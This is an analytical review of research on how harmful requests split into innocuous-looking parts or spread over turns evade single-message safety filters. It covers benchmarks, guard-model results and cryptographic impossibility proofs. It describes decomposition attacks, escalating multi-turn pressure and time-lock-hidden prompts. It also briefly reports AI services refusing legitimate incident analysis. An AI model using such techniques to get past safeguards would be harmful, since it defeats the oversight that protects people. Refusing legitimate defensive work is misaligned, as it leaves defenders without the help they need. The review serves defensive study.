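Brown and colleagues cite the case of a person who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. Among other things, the person had asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which many people have an ordinary reason to ask. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the harm in such cases depends on who is asking and why, so a safeguard that judges only content will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones.

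Human experts have the same difficulty. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists sorted requests for help into groups. They put 50 in a separate group because the request described a capability with both good and bad uses, or did not make clear whether the sender had permission, what the target was or where the code would run. Either limited help or a refusal counts as a reasonable response to these requests in the study.

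Defenders have met such refusals in a real attack as well as in the competition described earlier. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face, commercial AI services blocked its staff's attempts to analyse material from the attack, and the team switched to an open model on the company's own machines.

### Where the argument stops

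The argument applies in full only when harmful and harmless users send identical messages, and often they don't. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* says only that incident responders and attackers can send the same request, which does not show how often they do or how often a filter will err. The Las Vegas attacker also asked about explosive targets, which fewer people do. Someone who splits up a harmful task may also leave traces in the parts, such as an unusual combination of details.

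A filter can use such differences, but only to the extent that they exist. Let *P*<sub>M</sub>(*m*) be the share of malicious users' messages that read *m*, and *P*<sub>H</sub>(*m*) the same share for honest users. For any filter and any threshold, with detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

*d* − *f* ≤ ½ Σ<sub>m</sub> |*P*<sub>M</sub>(*m*) − *P*<sub>H</sub>(*m*)|.

The detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the share of the two distributions that does not overlap. If they overlap by 90%, the difference is at most ten percentage points.

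Nobody knows how much the parts of harmful requests overlap with ordinary questions in real traffic, but Brown and colleagues provide a rough indication. They split up biology and cybersecurity questions, some that guarded models refuse and some that they answer, and tested whether Llama Guard 3 could tell the two sets of parts apart. Its AUC was 0.60, rising to 0.76 after they trained it on examples produced in the same way. The parts therefore still differed in ways a filter could use, though the guard missed much of this difference before the training. However, when they analyzed another model's activations, parts from a finer split looked more like ordinary questions.

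### Six chances to be caught

A request in six parts also gives the filter six chances to object. If the filter flags each message with probability *p*, and if the flags are independent of one another, the chance of at least one flag in *k* messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose the filter flags each part of a malicious request 5% of the time and each technical question from an honest user 3% of the time. Over six messages, the malicious user has about a 26% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>), and the honest user has about a 17% chance (1 − 0.97<sup>6</sup>).

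| Messages | Malicious user flagged at least once | Honest user flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 6 | 26% | 17% |
| 20 | 64% | 46% |
| 50 | 92% | 78% |

The more messages people send, the more likely the filter is to flag them, whether or not they are malicious. Over a long enough history, it flags nearly everyone. If 10,000 people each send just six such messages and ten of those people are malicious, the filter flags about three of the ten and about 1,670 of the others.

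The flags are probably not independent. Successive messages tend to share a subject and vocabulary, so a filter that passes one is more likely to pass the next. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) measured 66 properties of 202 conversations turn by turn. The average correlation between one turn and the next ranged from −0.39 to 0.92, depending on the property. One of the study's four users supplied 79% of the data, so these figures are better evidence that dependence exists than of its strength for a filter's flags. In the example, the chances would stay at 5% and 3% if the six flags always occurred together, and would reach 30% and 18% if no two ever did. Dependence also concentrates the false alarms on the same people.

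A flag achieves little if the filter blocks one message and keeps no record of it. The user still has the other five answers and can reword the sixth question. The operator could instead act only after two flags. Again assuming independence, this would catch 3.3% of the malicious users and 1.2% of the honest ones. The ratio is better, but very few malicious users are caught, and counting flags requires a memory that a prompt filter does not have.

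An operator who keeps each message's score also needs a good way to combine the scores. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows that a weighted average is a poor choice because it doesn't rise when a user keeps sending messages with the same score. If every message scores 0.5, the average never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll's alternative raises the total when suspicious messages persist, but it relies on rules that look for suspicious phrases. It caught none of the conversations that escalated in innocuous language, because the rules found no suspicious phrases to score.

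## How much spread-out misuse do single-message filters catch in tests?

A test of filters against harmful requests split into parts has to measure how often the filter flags the parts and whether the parts that get through help the attacker. Many older tests cannot show that help, because weak models can already do the tasks. Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tried scored above 80% on HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks with a simple jailbreak. Other tests are too mild to trigger safeguards. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons, so an attacker would have no reason to split them up.

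### Questions worth splitting up

Brown and colleagues built *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* to fill this gap. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, then filtered the results three times. First, they kept only the questions that three strong, compliant models answered the same way, and treated that answer as correct. Of the 4,042 questions left, they kept the 1,227 that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused. Finally, they dropped every question that two weaker models could answer reliably. This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the original candidates. They made a set of 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way.

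In the main test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, split each question into parts, sent these to a stronger model and used the replies to choose an answer. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly through each route, with the best of four jailbreak methods for comparison.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Sub-requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
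| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting a question into sub-requests outperformed jailbreaks most clearly on GPT-5, the model that was hardest to misuse directly. Gemini answered most of the questions when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked better on it than sub-requests did.

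The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% makes GPT-5's contribution look larger than it was. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses often can score far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it did every step alone, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 percentage points. An attacker who already had Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, would have gained nothing, because that model answered 73% of the questions with or without GPT-5's help.

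Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the percentages describe the systems of 2025. The researchers' method of choosing questions is still useful because it separates help that an attacker needed from help that was already available.

### How well a guard model recognised the parts

These scores reflect the models' own refusals. In the test described earlier, Brown and colleagues used a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, which read one prompt at a time. It detected jailbreaks more easily than decomposed requests.

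| Prompts | AUC, standard Llama Guard 3 | AUC after training on the same kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Decomposed requests | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Training helped the guard with both jailbreaks and decomposed requests, but after training it was still only slightly better on decomposed requests than it had been on jailbreaks before. The test also favoured it, because the researchers trained it on a fifth of the prompts and tested it on others that the same model had written. An operator rarely has examples of the exact method an attacker will use.

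Not all of the sub-requests were innocuous. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them, so a more capable filter might detect signs of harm that Llama Guard 3 missed. It would also have to let the ordinary biology questions through.

### Adding a memory for each user

Brown and colleagues then tried judging users instead of prompts. The simplest method stores only a user's most recent queries, but a user can push the harmful ones out by asking enough harmless questions. Their alternative keeps the 30 prompts from the user's whole history that the retrained Llama Guard 3 scores as most suspicious. A second model then classifies the user as harmful or not based on all 30 together.

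With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A memory seems to help most when the model reading it reasons well about several prompts at once.

Harmless queries still make misuse harder to detect. The next table shows what share of each detector's flags were correct as the researchers mixed more harmless prompts in with the harmful ones. Each detector was set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

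| Harmful share of a malicious user's prompts | Correct flags, single prompts | Correct flags, users with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.1% | 17.4% |

The middle column counts flagged prompts and the last counts flagged users, so the two are not strictly comparable. The single-prompt detector was barely better than chance; when one prompt in ten was harmful, random flags would have been right 10% of the time. The memory did much better when harmful prompts were diluted with harmless ones, but more than four in five of its flags were wrong even in the easiest case. An operator could use it to choose histories for closer review, though it is hardly accurate enough to ban people automatically. The design also depends on the operator being able to trace all of a person's queries to one account.

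### Agents that receive one step at a time

Multiple-choice questions test knowledge, but an agent can carry out a harmful task itself. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat software. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

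The researchers designed the tasks to be split up. They wrote 101 templates by hand, each setting out the steps of a harmful project and how they depend on one another, and filled these in from a catalogue of 335 ordinary operations, such as querying a database or posting a message. Concrete details can make an ordinary operation look harmful, as when the rows to be inserted are backdated entries in an audit log. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o divide each task so that no subtask would combine an operation with the details that made it look harmful. Each task yielded three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six.

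To check that the subtasks looked harmless alone, Kothamasu and colleagues showed each subtask to three guard models without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of them harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. In a sample of 150, human judgements based on the same information agreed with the guards' harmless labels 95% to 99% of the time, so it would be unfair to call these labels mistakes.

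These percentages are for subtasks, not whole tasks. If flags are independent, as in the earlier calculation, a filter that flags 3% of messages would flag at least one message in about 17% of six-part tasks.

The rest of the experiment tests the agents' own judgement, because the researchers put no guard in front of them. They gave seven agents each task whole, then one subtask at a time, clearing the conversation after each subtask but keeping any changes to files and databases. Like a prompt filter, the agent had no record of the earlier requests.

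Six of the seven agents refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks and fully completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks were split, they refused at least one part of only 5.5% to 16.6% of them and completed between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of whole tasks and 2% of split ones, and its completion rate doubled from 16% to 32%.

Most of the unfinished projects failed because the agent made errors, not because it refused. Two of the newest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 respectively. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. If they are right, the lower rates are weak evidence about the newer models' safeguards, and could rise as the models become more reliable.

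The researchers measured misuse uplift against a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. That model completed none of the undivided tasks, so the measured uplift equals the agents' full success rate on the divided ones. But an attacker could also remove the refusals from a larger open model, and using that stronger baseline would probably reduce the uplift.

### A patient who keeps asking

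Some people spread a request over several turns by asking openly, then asking again with more pressure after a refusal. Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested this in *MultiTurnPSB* with 466 questions a patient might ask a medical chatbot, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound. After each reply, another language model wrote a more insistent follow-up, for example one saying that no doctor was available.

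OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini gave unsafe replies to 35% of the opening questions and to 79% by the fourth turn. Nearly all of the rise came at the second turn. Follow-ups written in advance raised the figure to only 59%, so attackers benefit considerably from being able to respond to the model's answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of unsafe replies fell instead, from 32% at the first turn to 4% at the fourth. By then, it explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 39% of its replies. This result depends partly on the attacker. When Claude itself wrote the follow-ups, 49% of its second replies were unsafe, compared with 28% with the original attacker. The later turns of that experiment are unusable because Claude often refused to write the attacker's messages.

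GPT-4.1 mini and Claude would have looked equally safe in a test that used only opening questions. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar gap for decomposed requests. None of 100 single-turn attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, but 75.7% of attacks split over four turns did, even with a sequential monitor running. No single-turn attacks succeeded against OLMo 3.1 either, and only 5.0% of the split attacks did.

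Sheoran and Hao then added a classifier to GPT-4.1 mini's input. It read the latest message and the whole conversation before it, which makes it broader than a prompt filter. When it detected a risk, it placed a warning before the message for the chatbot to read, instead of blocking the message. The share of fourth replies that were unsafe fell from 79% to 27%.

Much of the remaining harm probably occurred because the classifier warned the chatbot about harmful messages instead of blocking them. On the same kind of conversation, the classifier missed only 1% to 7% of harmful turns. By the fourth turn it misidentified the type of risk about half the time, but it still detected a risk. Many of the remaining unsafe replies must therefore have followed a warning, and blocking those messages would have prevented them.

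Blocking would also have made false alarms more serious. The classifier flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe questions written to resemble dangerous ones, so the rate for ordinary patients would presumably be lower. Using Claude as the classifier reduced the false alarms to 16 of the 100 and the share of harmful opening questions missed from 5.4% to 0.9%. Changing a classifier's threshold cannot lower both rates at once.

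This test should be easier for a filter than DecompBench, because the opening question often states the risky subject outright. Its results are therefore weak evidence about requests whose parts look harmless. The grading also adds some uncertainty, because GPT-4o mini both wrote most of the attacks and judged the replies.

### Small classifiers against large judges

An operator may only be able to afford to run a small classifier on every message. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs. An encoder processes the whole text at once and produces a label. A decoder, the design behind chatbots and many guard models, processes text from left to right and generates its verdict as text.

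The researchers trained two encoders, Ettin-150M and Ettin-400M, with 150 million and 400 million parameters. They tested these and several decoders on 42,899 exchanges with four recent models. Some exchanges used a single prompt, and others followed one of three multi-turn methods, including decomposition. Each encoder and decoder judged an exchange by reading only the final question and reply.

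| Judge | Harm missed, single prompts | Harm missed, decomposition | Share of all exchanges flagged | Median time per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin-150M | 30.5% | 50.6% | 4.8% | 16 ms |
| Ettin-400M | 13.2% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 20 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.8% | 67.1% | 3.5% | 917 ms |
| A Claude model with written instructions | 2.6% | 0.0% | 25.1% | not measured |

The larger encoder missed far less than Llama Guard 4 and took about a fiftieth of the time, but it raised more false alarms, and only 30% of its flags were correct. The Claude judge missed no harm in the decomposed exchanges, but 81% of its flags across the whole test were wrong.

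Ettin-400M did no worse on decomposition than on single prompts, probably because of how the test ended. After asking the separate questions, the attacker asked the model to combine its answers, so the final reply could contain the whole harmful result. A judge that reads this reply has a much easier task than a prompt filter that reads one of the earlier questions. DecompBench has no such combined reply.

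The labels also make the exact miss rates doubtful. Jeon and colleagues took the labels from the original prompts and did not label the replies separately, so a judge could be marked wrong for correctly passing a harmless reply to a harmful prompt. The published rates imply that fewer than 5% of the exchanges counted as harmful, which is surprisingly low for benchmarks made up largely of hazardous prompts.

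Better labels may be hard to get. Agreement among the seven automated judges that labelled the researchers' training data was 0.23 overall and 0.095 on decomposition, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. When judges disagree this much about which replies are harmful, the choice of judge can change a study's result.

### Why the results conflict

In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared TurnGate, a monitor they built, with existing guards. One of those guards, Llama Guard, missed 99.8% of the harmful dialogues in their test. Yet Pramod and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.904 for a monitor that scores one message at a time. Both results can be right because the detectors in the two studies had very different tasks.

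| Study | Harmful material | Harmless comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Dialogues that had succeeded against commercial models | Dialogues with the same technical vocabulary | Llama Guard flagged 0.2% of harmful dialogues |
| *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* | Harmful conversations of several kinds | Conversations matched for length and topic | AUC of about 0.55 |
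| Brown and colleagues | Parts of questions that Claude refuses | Parts of questions that models answer | AUC of 0.60 |
| Kothamasu and colleagues | Subtasks written to look harmless | None | Guards flagged about 3% of subtasks |
| Pramod and colleagues | An agent's own messages during divided tasks | An agent's messages during harmless tasks | AUC of 0.904 |

The parts differed in how harmless they were. Shen and colleagues used an automated attacker that adapted its questions to a commercial model's replies, going back to try another path whenever the model refused or gave a useless answer. The researchers kept only the successful conversations, so nearly every question in them had already got past one set of safeguards, and it is not surprising that a second set also let them through. A patient attacker could make the same selection, so this is a reasonable test of skilled misuse. It is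 less informative about people who write their questions once and don't revise them.

Pramod and colleagues had a model play an agent that carried out fixed lists of sub-requests. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email, sends it, collects the passwords that come back and logs in with them. Some of these actions look criminal even without context. Their monitor rated the actions rather than the user's prompts, so its AUC of 0.904 doesn't measure how well a prompt filter works.

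Researchers also differ in how much of a conversation they give a guard model. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* ran Llama Guard on the user's messages alone, which it acknowledged is narrower than the model's intended use on prompts and replies. Pramod and colleagues gave Llama Guard 4 the whole conversation so far, including the agent's side. A low score on isolated prompts is a fair result for a prompt filter, but it does not show that the same guard model would fail with more context.

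The choice of harmless examples can affect results just as much. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, the highest score of any single message barely separated harmful conversations from harmless ones on the same topics. Catching 90% of the harmful conversations would have meant flagging two-thirds of the harmless ones. Harmless conversations on unrelated topics, such as requests for recipes, would have been much easier to distinguish from the harmful ones.

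The effect on the AUC is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share *w* of the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones and the rest are unrelated. Then

AUC = *w* · AUC<sub>similar</sub> + (1 − *w*) · AUC<sub>unrelated</sub>.

If a filter has an AUC of 0.55 against harmless messages that resemble the harmful ones and 0.95 against unrelated ones, its overall AUC on the same harmful messages is 0.55 when every harmless message is similar and 0.91 when only one in ten is. The higher figure may better describe the filter's average performance, because ordinary traffic is mostly unrelated to any serious harm. The lower figure describes how well it distinguishes attackers from the chemists and security staff who send similar messages and probably far outnumber them.

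Finally, a miss rate, unlike an AUC, depends on the threshold for flagging. In the test by Shen and colleagues, Llama Guard flagged only 0.2% of the harmful dialogues and 0.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more harmful dialogues. It is unclear how many more, but the results for the other guard in the comparison, a version of Qwen3Guard, suggest that a badly chosen threshold was not the only problem. That guard caught 21% of the harmful dialogues and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, while flagging 14% of all dialogues at random would have caught 14% of the harmful ones.

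At a fixed threshold that flagged up to 10% of harmless tasks, the monitor with an AUC of 0.904 still missed more than a fifth of harmful ones. A 10% false-alarm rate is far too high for ordinary traffic.

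## Is the weakness one of principle or of present filters?

Some of the misses in these tests come from flaws in today's filters that better training data or a better threshold would fix. Others would remain, because no amount of training can enable a filter to distinguish between two people who send the same message. Researchers have also proved limits on filters that run much faster than the model they protect, and on any system that tries to give useful answers without revealing too much.

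### Computation that the filter cannot afford

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to study filters placed in front of a language model. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and that it can learn from examples and from test prompts sent to the model, but has no access to the model's internal workings once in use. They also assume that harmless prompts vary widely and that the filter must let nearly all of them through, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

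The last assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the maker multiplies two secret primes *p* and *q* to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and publishes *n* and *r*. The solution is

*r*<sup>(2<sup>*t*</sup>)</sup> mod *n*,

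which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and taking the remainder after division by *n*. Without the primes, a solver has to do the squarings one after another. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker knows the primes and can replace the huge exponent 2<sup>*t*</sup> with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that *n* = 77. Squaring ten times and keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The shortcut gives the same answer, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60, and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a *t* of one trillion, the shortcut takes a few thousand steps, while repeated squaring takes a trillion.

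### The theorem

Let *G* be a source of harmless prompts, *M* a model that spends about *t* steps of computation on each token, and *m* a harmful request. Ball and colleagues prove that there are an attacker's prompt source *G*′ and an altered model *M*′ with three properties:

1. Given a prompt from *G*′(*m*), *M*′ answers almost exactly as *M* would answer *m*.
2. Given a prompt from *G*, *M*′ almost always answers exactly as *M* would.
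3. For some fixed *ε* between 0 and 1, every filter *F* that runs in much less than *t*<sup>*ε*</sup> steps satisfies

|Pr[*F* flags a prompt from *G*′(*m*)] − Pr[*F* flags a prompt from *G*]| ≤ *λ*<sup>−*c*</sup>,

where *λ* measures the size of the cryptographic keys and *c* is a positive constant. The left side is the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. As the keys get longer, the gap shrinks towards zero, and the filter does no better than flagging at random.

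The proof uses the fact that a harmless request can be worded in many ways. A program that writes such requests makes random choices about the wording. *G*′ instead takes these choices from a time-lock puzzle that contains the harmful request. The puzzle looks like random numbers to anyone without the time to solve it, so the prompt looks ordinary. *M*′ recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and answers the hidden request.

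Ball and colleagues prove several variants of their result, including some that cover stronger filters because the attacker and the model share a key.

| What the filter does | What the attacker and the model share | Filters covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Nothing secret | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Blocks prompts | A secret key | Any efficient filter | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
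| Blocks prompts | A public key, which the filter also has | Any efficient filter | Public-key encryption |
| Blocks replies | Nothing secret | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Rewrites prompts | A secret key | Any efficient filter limited to certain edits | A hidden watermark that survives those edits |

("Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.)

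The result on replies applies only to those whose harm nobody can recognise in a reasonable time, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. Ball and colleagues note that when harm is easy to recognise, a reply filter is trivial to build. Instructions for a novice fall into this easier case, because they must be readable to be useful and a filter can therefore check them.

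### How much the theorem proves

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the theorem as showing that any filter-based protection can be bypassed, now and with any future technology. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) are more careful in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem. They point out that it doesn't make every deployed model open to attack. *M*′ is a new model, built around *M* to look for hidden puzzles and act on them. A developer who trained a model honestly has no particular reason to think it does this.

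Ball and colleagues acknowledge that *M*′ is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. Their example is from 2016, when thieves took more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. This is a fair reason not to dismiss such results, but it doesn't show how likely this particular weakness is to become real, because people forget the many similar flaws that nobody exploited.

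*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives a better reason to take *M*′ seriously. A regulator or another outside body may impose a filter on a model it can't inspect. The filter then has to work whatever the model is like inside, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. This argument is strong when the model itself is untrusted, but much weaker for an operator who trusts the model and worries about its users.

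With an honest model, an attacker would have to ask openly for the hidden text to be decoded. Even if a filter could not read that text, it could detect that something unreadable was there and block it, though this would also block some encoded material sent for good reasons.

In the later version's small experiments, Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and 66% to 88% of them in simple encodings. ShieldGemma, a smaller guard from Google, let through 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% when encoded. Quanta Magazine describes a related attack that obtained forbidden information from several commercial chatbots.

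These failures are real, but they are poor evidence for the theorem, which is about puzzles that a fast filter could not solve however much it was trained. Simple encodings take almost no computation to undo, so a guard with billions of parameters probably had the computing power to decode them but not the training. Further training could fix that.

It is also hard to tell whether a given filter is fast enough, relative to its model, for the theorem to apply. Suppose the model uses a trillion steps. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit *t*<sup>*ε*</sup> is a million steps, or a millionth of the model's computation. If *ε* is 0.9, it is about 6%. Anthropic's current classifiers add about 1% to computation, so they would be within the limit if *ε* is 0.9 but far above it if *ε* is 0.5. The theorem doesn't give a value for *ε*. Cryptographers believe, though nobody has proved, that repeated squaring has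 no substantial shortcut without the primes, which suggests a value close to 1.

Requests spread over several turns raise a different problem. In the theorem, one prompt contains the entire harmful request, but the filter doesn't have enough time to find it. When a request is split across turns, nothing is hidden within any single message, but the rest of the request is in other messages. A filter with unlimited computing power would solve every time-lock puzzle and still find nothing wrong with a message that looks harmless on its own. A fast filter that read the whole conversation could still miss a request hidden in a time-lock puzzle.

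### A stronger filter, or one that looks inside

The main theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald give three reasons for leaving that case aside. If such a filter could be trusted, the operator could use it in place of the model. If it couldn't be trusted, making it safe would be as hard as making the model safe. Finally, the theorem treats the model as a black box, and judging an equally powerful filter would require looking inside. Attackers might still design prompts that fool such a filter.

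The two points about trust assume that the model is the threat. An operator who is worried about users could run a second copy of the same model as the filter. The copy could solve any puzzle that the model can. This would roughly double the compute needed to read each prompt, but that might be justified for a few high-risk subjects.

An option that takes less computation is to read the model's internal activity. The model has to unlock a locked request before answering it, so a detector with access to that activity may find the request without solving the puzzle itself. The theorem assumes a filter without this access, so it doesn't apply to such a detector, nor does it guarantee that one would succeed.

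Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs both computing resources comparable to the model's and access to the model's internals, and that investment in safety must match or exceed investment in capability. Their main theorem supports only the weaker claim that a prompt filter needs comparable computing resources, access to the internals, or both. When the attacker and the model share a secret key, extra computing power is no longer enough, and access to the internals is the more plausible solution.

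### Could better code-breaking undo the result?

The theorem depends on certain problems staying hard, and cryptanalysis advanced quickly in 2026. An efficient method of factoring large numbers would break the squaring puzzle, because the filter could find *p* and *q* and use the maker's shortcut. No such method for ordinary computers is publicly known. Factoring one record-sized number wouldn't be enough, since an attacker can easily choose larger primes.

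A large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles that they expect to resist quantum computers, using "learning with errors", a problem about solving equations with noise added. But Ball and colleagues proved their main theorem only for the squaring puzzle and left open whether it holds for others. Extending the theorem is difficult because the puzzle has to look random as well as be slow to solve.

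The version with a secret key would still work if factoring turned out to be easy, because it needs only one-way functions of some kind. For a single harmful prompt, it doesn't need even those if the attacker and the model share a random key as long as the message, because they can then use a one-time pad, which no amount of computation can break.

### Limits that do not depend on speed

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues described how permitted pieces can be combined into a forbidden text. They also derived limits on filtering from the theory of computation. One follows from Rice's theorem, which covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as sending a user's passwords to a stranger. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. A filter therefore can't correctly classify every program that a user might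 submit.

The paper notes that this theoretical limit doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real prompts and computers are finite. Antivirus software faces the same limit, and people still find it worth running.

Their other result does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a model can disguise its reply by any reversible rule, and the user may know how to reverse it. A filter that reads only the reply can't rule out that an innocent-looking text is a harmful one in disguise, so to be consistent it must allow everything or nothing. This all-or-nothing result no longer holds if the filter also reads the prompt, where the instruction to disguise the reply may be visible. An operator could also avoid the problem by approving a fixed list of prompts and replies in advance, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table.

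### Learning from permitted answers

These arguments concern open or disguised forbidden text, but a person who splits up a request may never need the model to produce such text. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, use the term "inferential adversary" for someone who asks permitted questions and uses the answers to become more confident of a forbidden conclusion.

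Suppose an assistant that manages a household's calendar must keep a surprise party secret from one member. She asks whether Saturday evening is free, how many chairs are in the living room and whether a cake has been delivered. No answer mentions a party, but her confidence that there will be one rises from 10% to 90%.

Glukhov and colleagues measure the leak as

leakage = *p*<sub>after</sub> · log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>),

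where *p*<sub>before</sub> and *p*<sub>after</sub> are the adversary's confidence in the forbidden answer before and after the conversation. With natural logarithms, the leak about the party is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only 0.02, because the adversary still doesn't believe the answer.

They used this measure to compare two automated attacks on a larger model. One attack used ordinary-looking sub-questions and the other searched for a jailbreak. Llama Guard 3 screened prompts and replies.

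| Attacking model | Subject | Leakage, sub-questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, sub-questions | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The sub-questions leaked more in every row and set off fewer flags, although the difference in leakage for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance. The test somewhat favoured the sub-questions, because the researchers chose questions that Llama Guard 3 flags when asked directly, and a jailbreak has to get some version of the question itself past the guard.

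### What a limit on leakage would cost

A defence against inferential adversaries has to limit how much the answers reveal in combination. Glukhov and colleagues define a safeguard that keeps the expected leakage from *k* exchanges below a limit *ε* (unrelated to the *ε* in the filtering theorem), for any questions the adversary asks and any prior knowledge within a given range. They took the idea partly from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what is released from a dataset. Researchers developed it because combinations of other details could still identify people after their names were removed.

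The information leaked in each exchange adds up over a conversation. If each exchange leaks at most *ε* and the answers are independent given what the adversary already believes, *k* exchanges leak at most *kε*. If the answers are dependent, the bound has an extra term for that dependence. To keep the total below a fixed amount, the operator must allow less leakage per exchange as the number of exchanges grows.

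The researchers' example of such a safeguard gives the real answer with probability

*s* = min(*ε* / *L*, 1),

and an empty reply the rest of the time. Here *L* is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak. Suppose *L* is 0.5 and the operator wants the total leakage to stay below 0.5 as well. If each person may ask one question, the system can always answer. If each may ask 20, the limit per answer is 0.025, and the system can give a real answer only 5% of the time. Usefulness to honest users falls by the same factor, to 5% of what it was.

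Even this gives only an average guarantee. Someone who asks 20 questions still has a 64% chance of getting at least one real answer (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>), and that answer may be the most revealing one. The operator would also have to know what adversaries already believe and count all of a person's questions, including those from other accounts, and no operator can do either reliably.

A more selective safeguard could limit answers only on subjects where leakage is likely. The operator would then have to judge which questions risk leakage, and filters already get this wrong when a harmful request is split into parts.

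Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for every safeguard that limits leakage in this way. An answer can be worth more than *ε* to an honest user only if the user and the adversary want to know different things, or if the answer makes the adversary more confident of a harmless conclusion. The bound is loose for a cook asking about cakes, whose interests barely overlap with a weapon-maker's, but much tighter for a toxicologist who needs to know how a nerve agent acts on the body.

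## How much is gained by reading the whole conversation?

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can treat two people differently even when they send the same message. "What time should everyone arrive?" is an ordinary question after a request for a dinner menu, but it may be part of planning a surprise party after a request for an excuse to keep a friend out of her flat. A prompt filter has to treat both people the same way. Reading the earlier messages helps only if they differ and the monitor uses the difference well.

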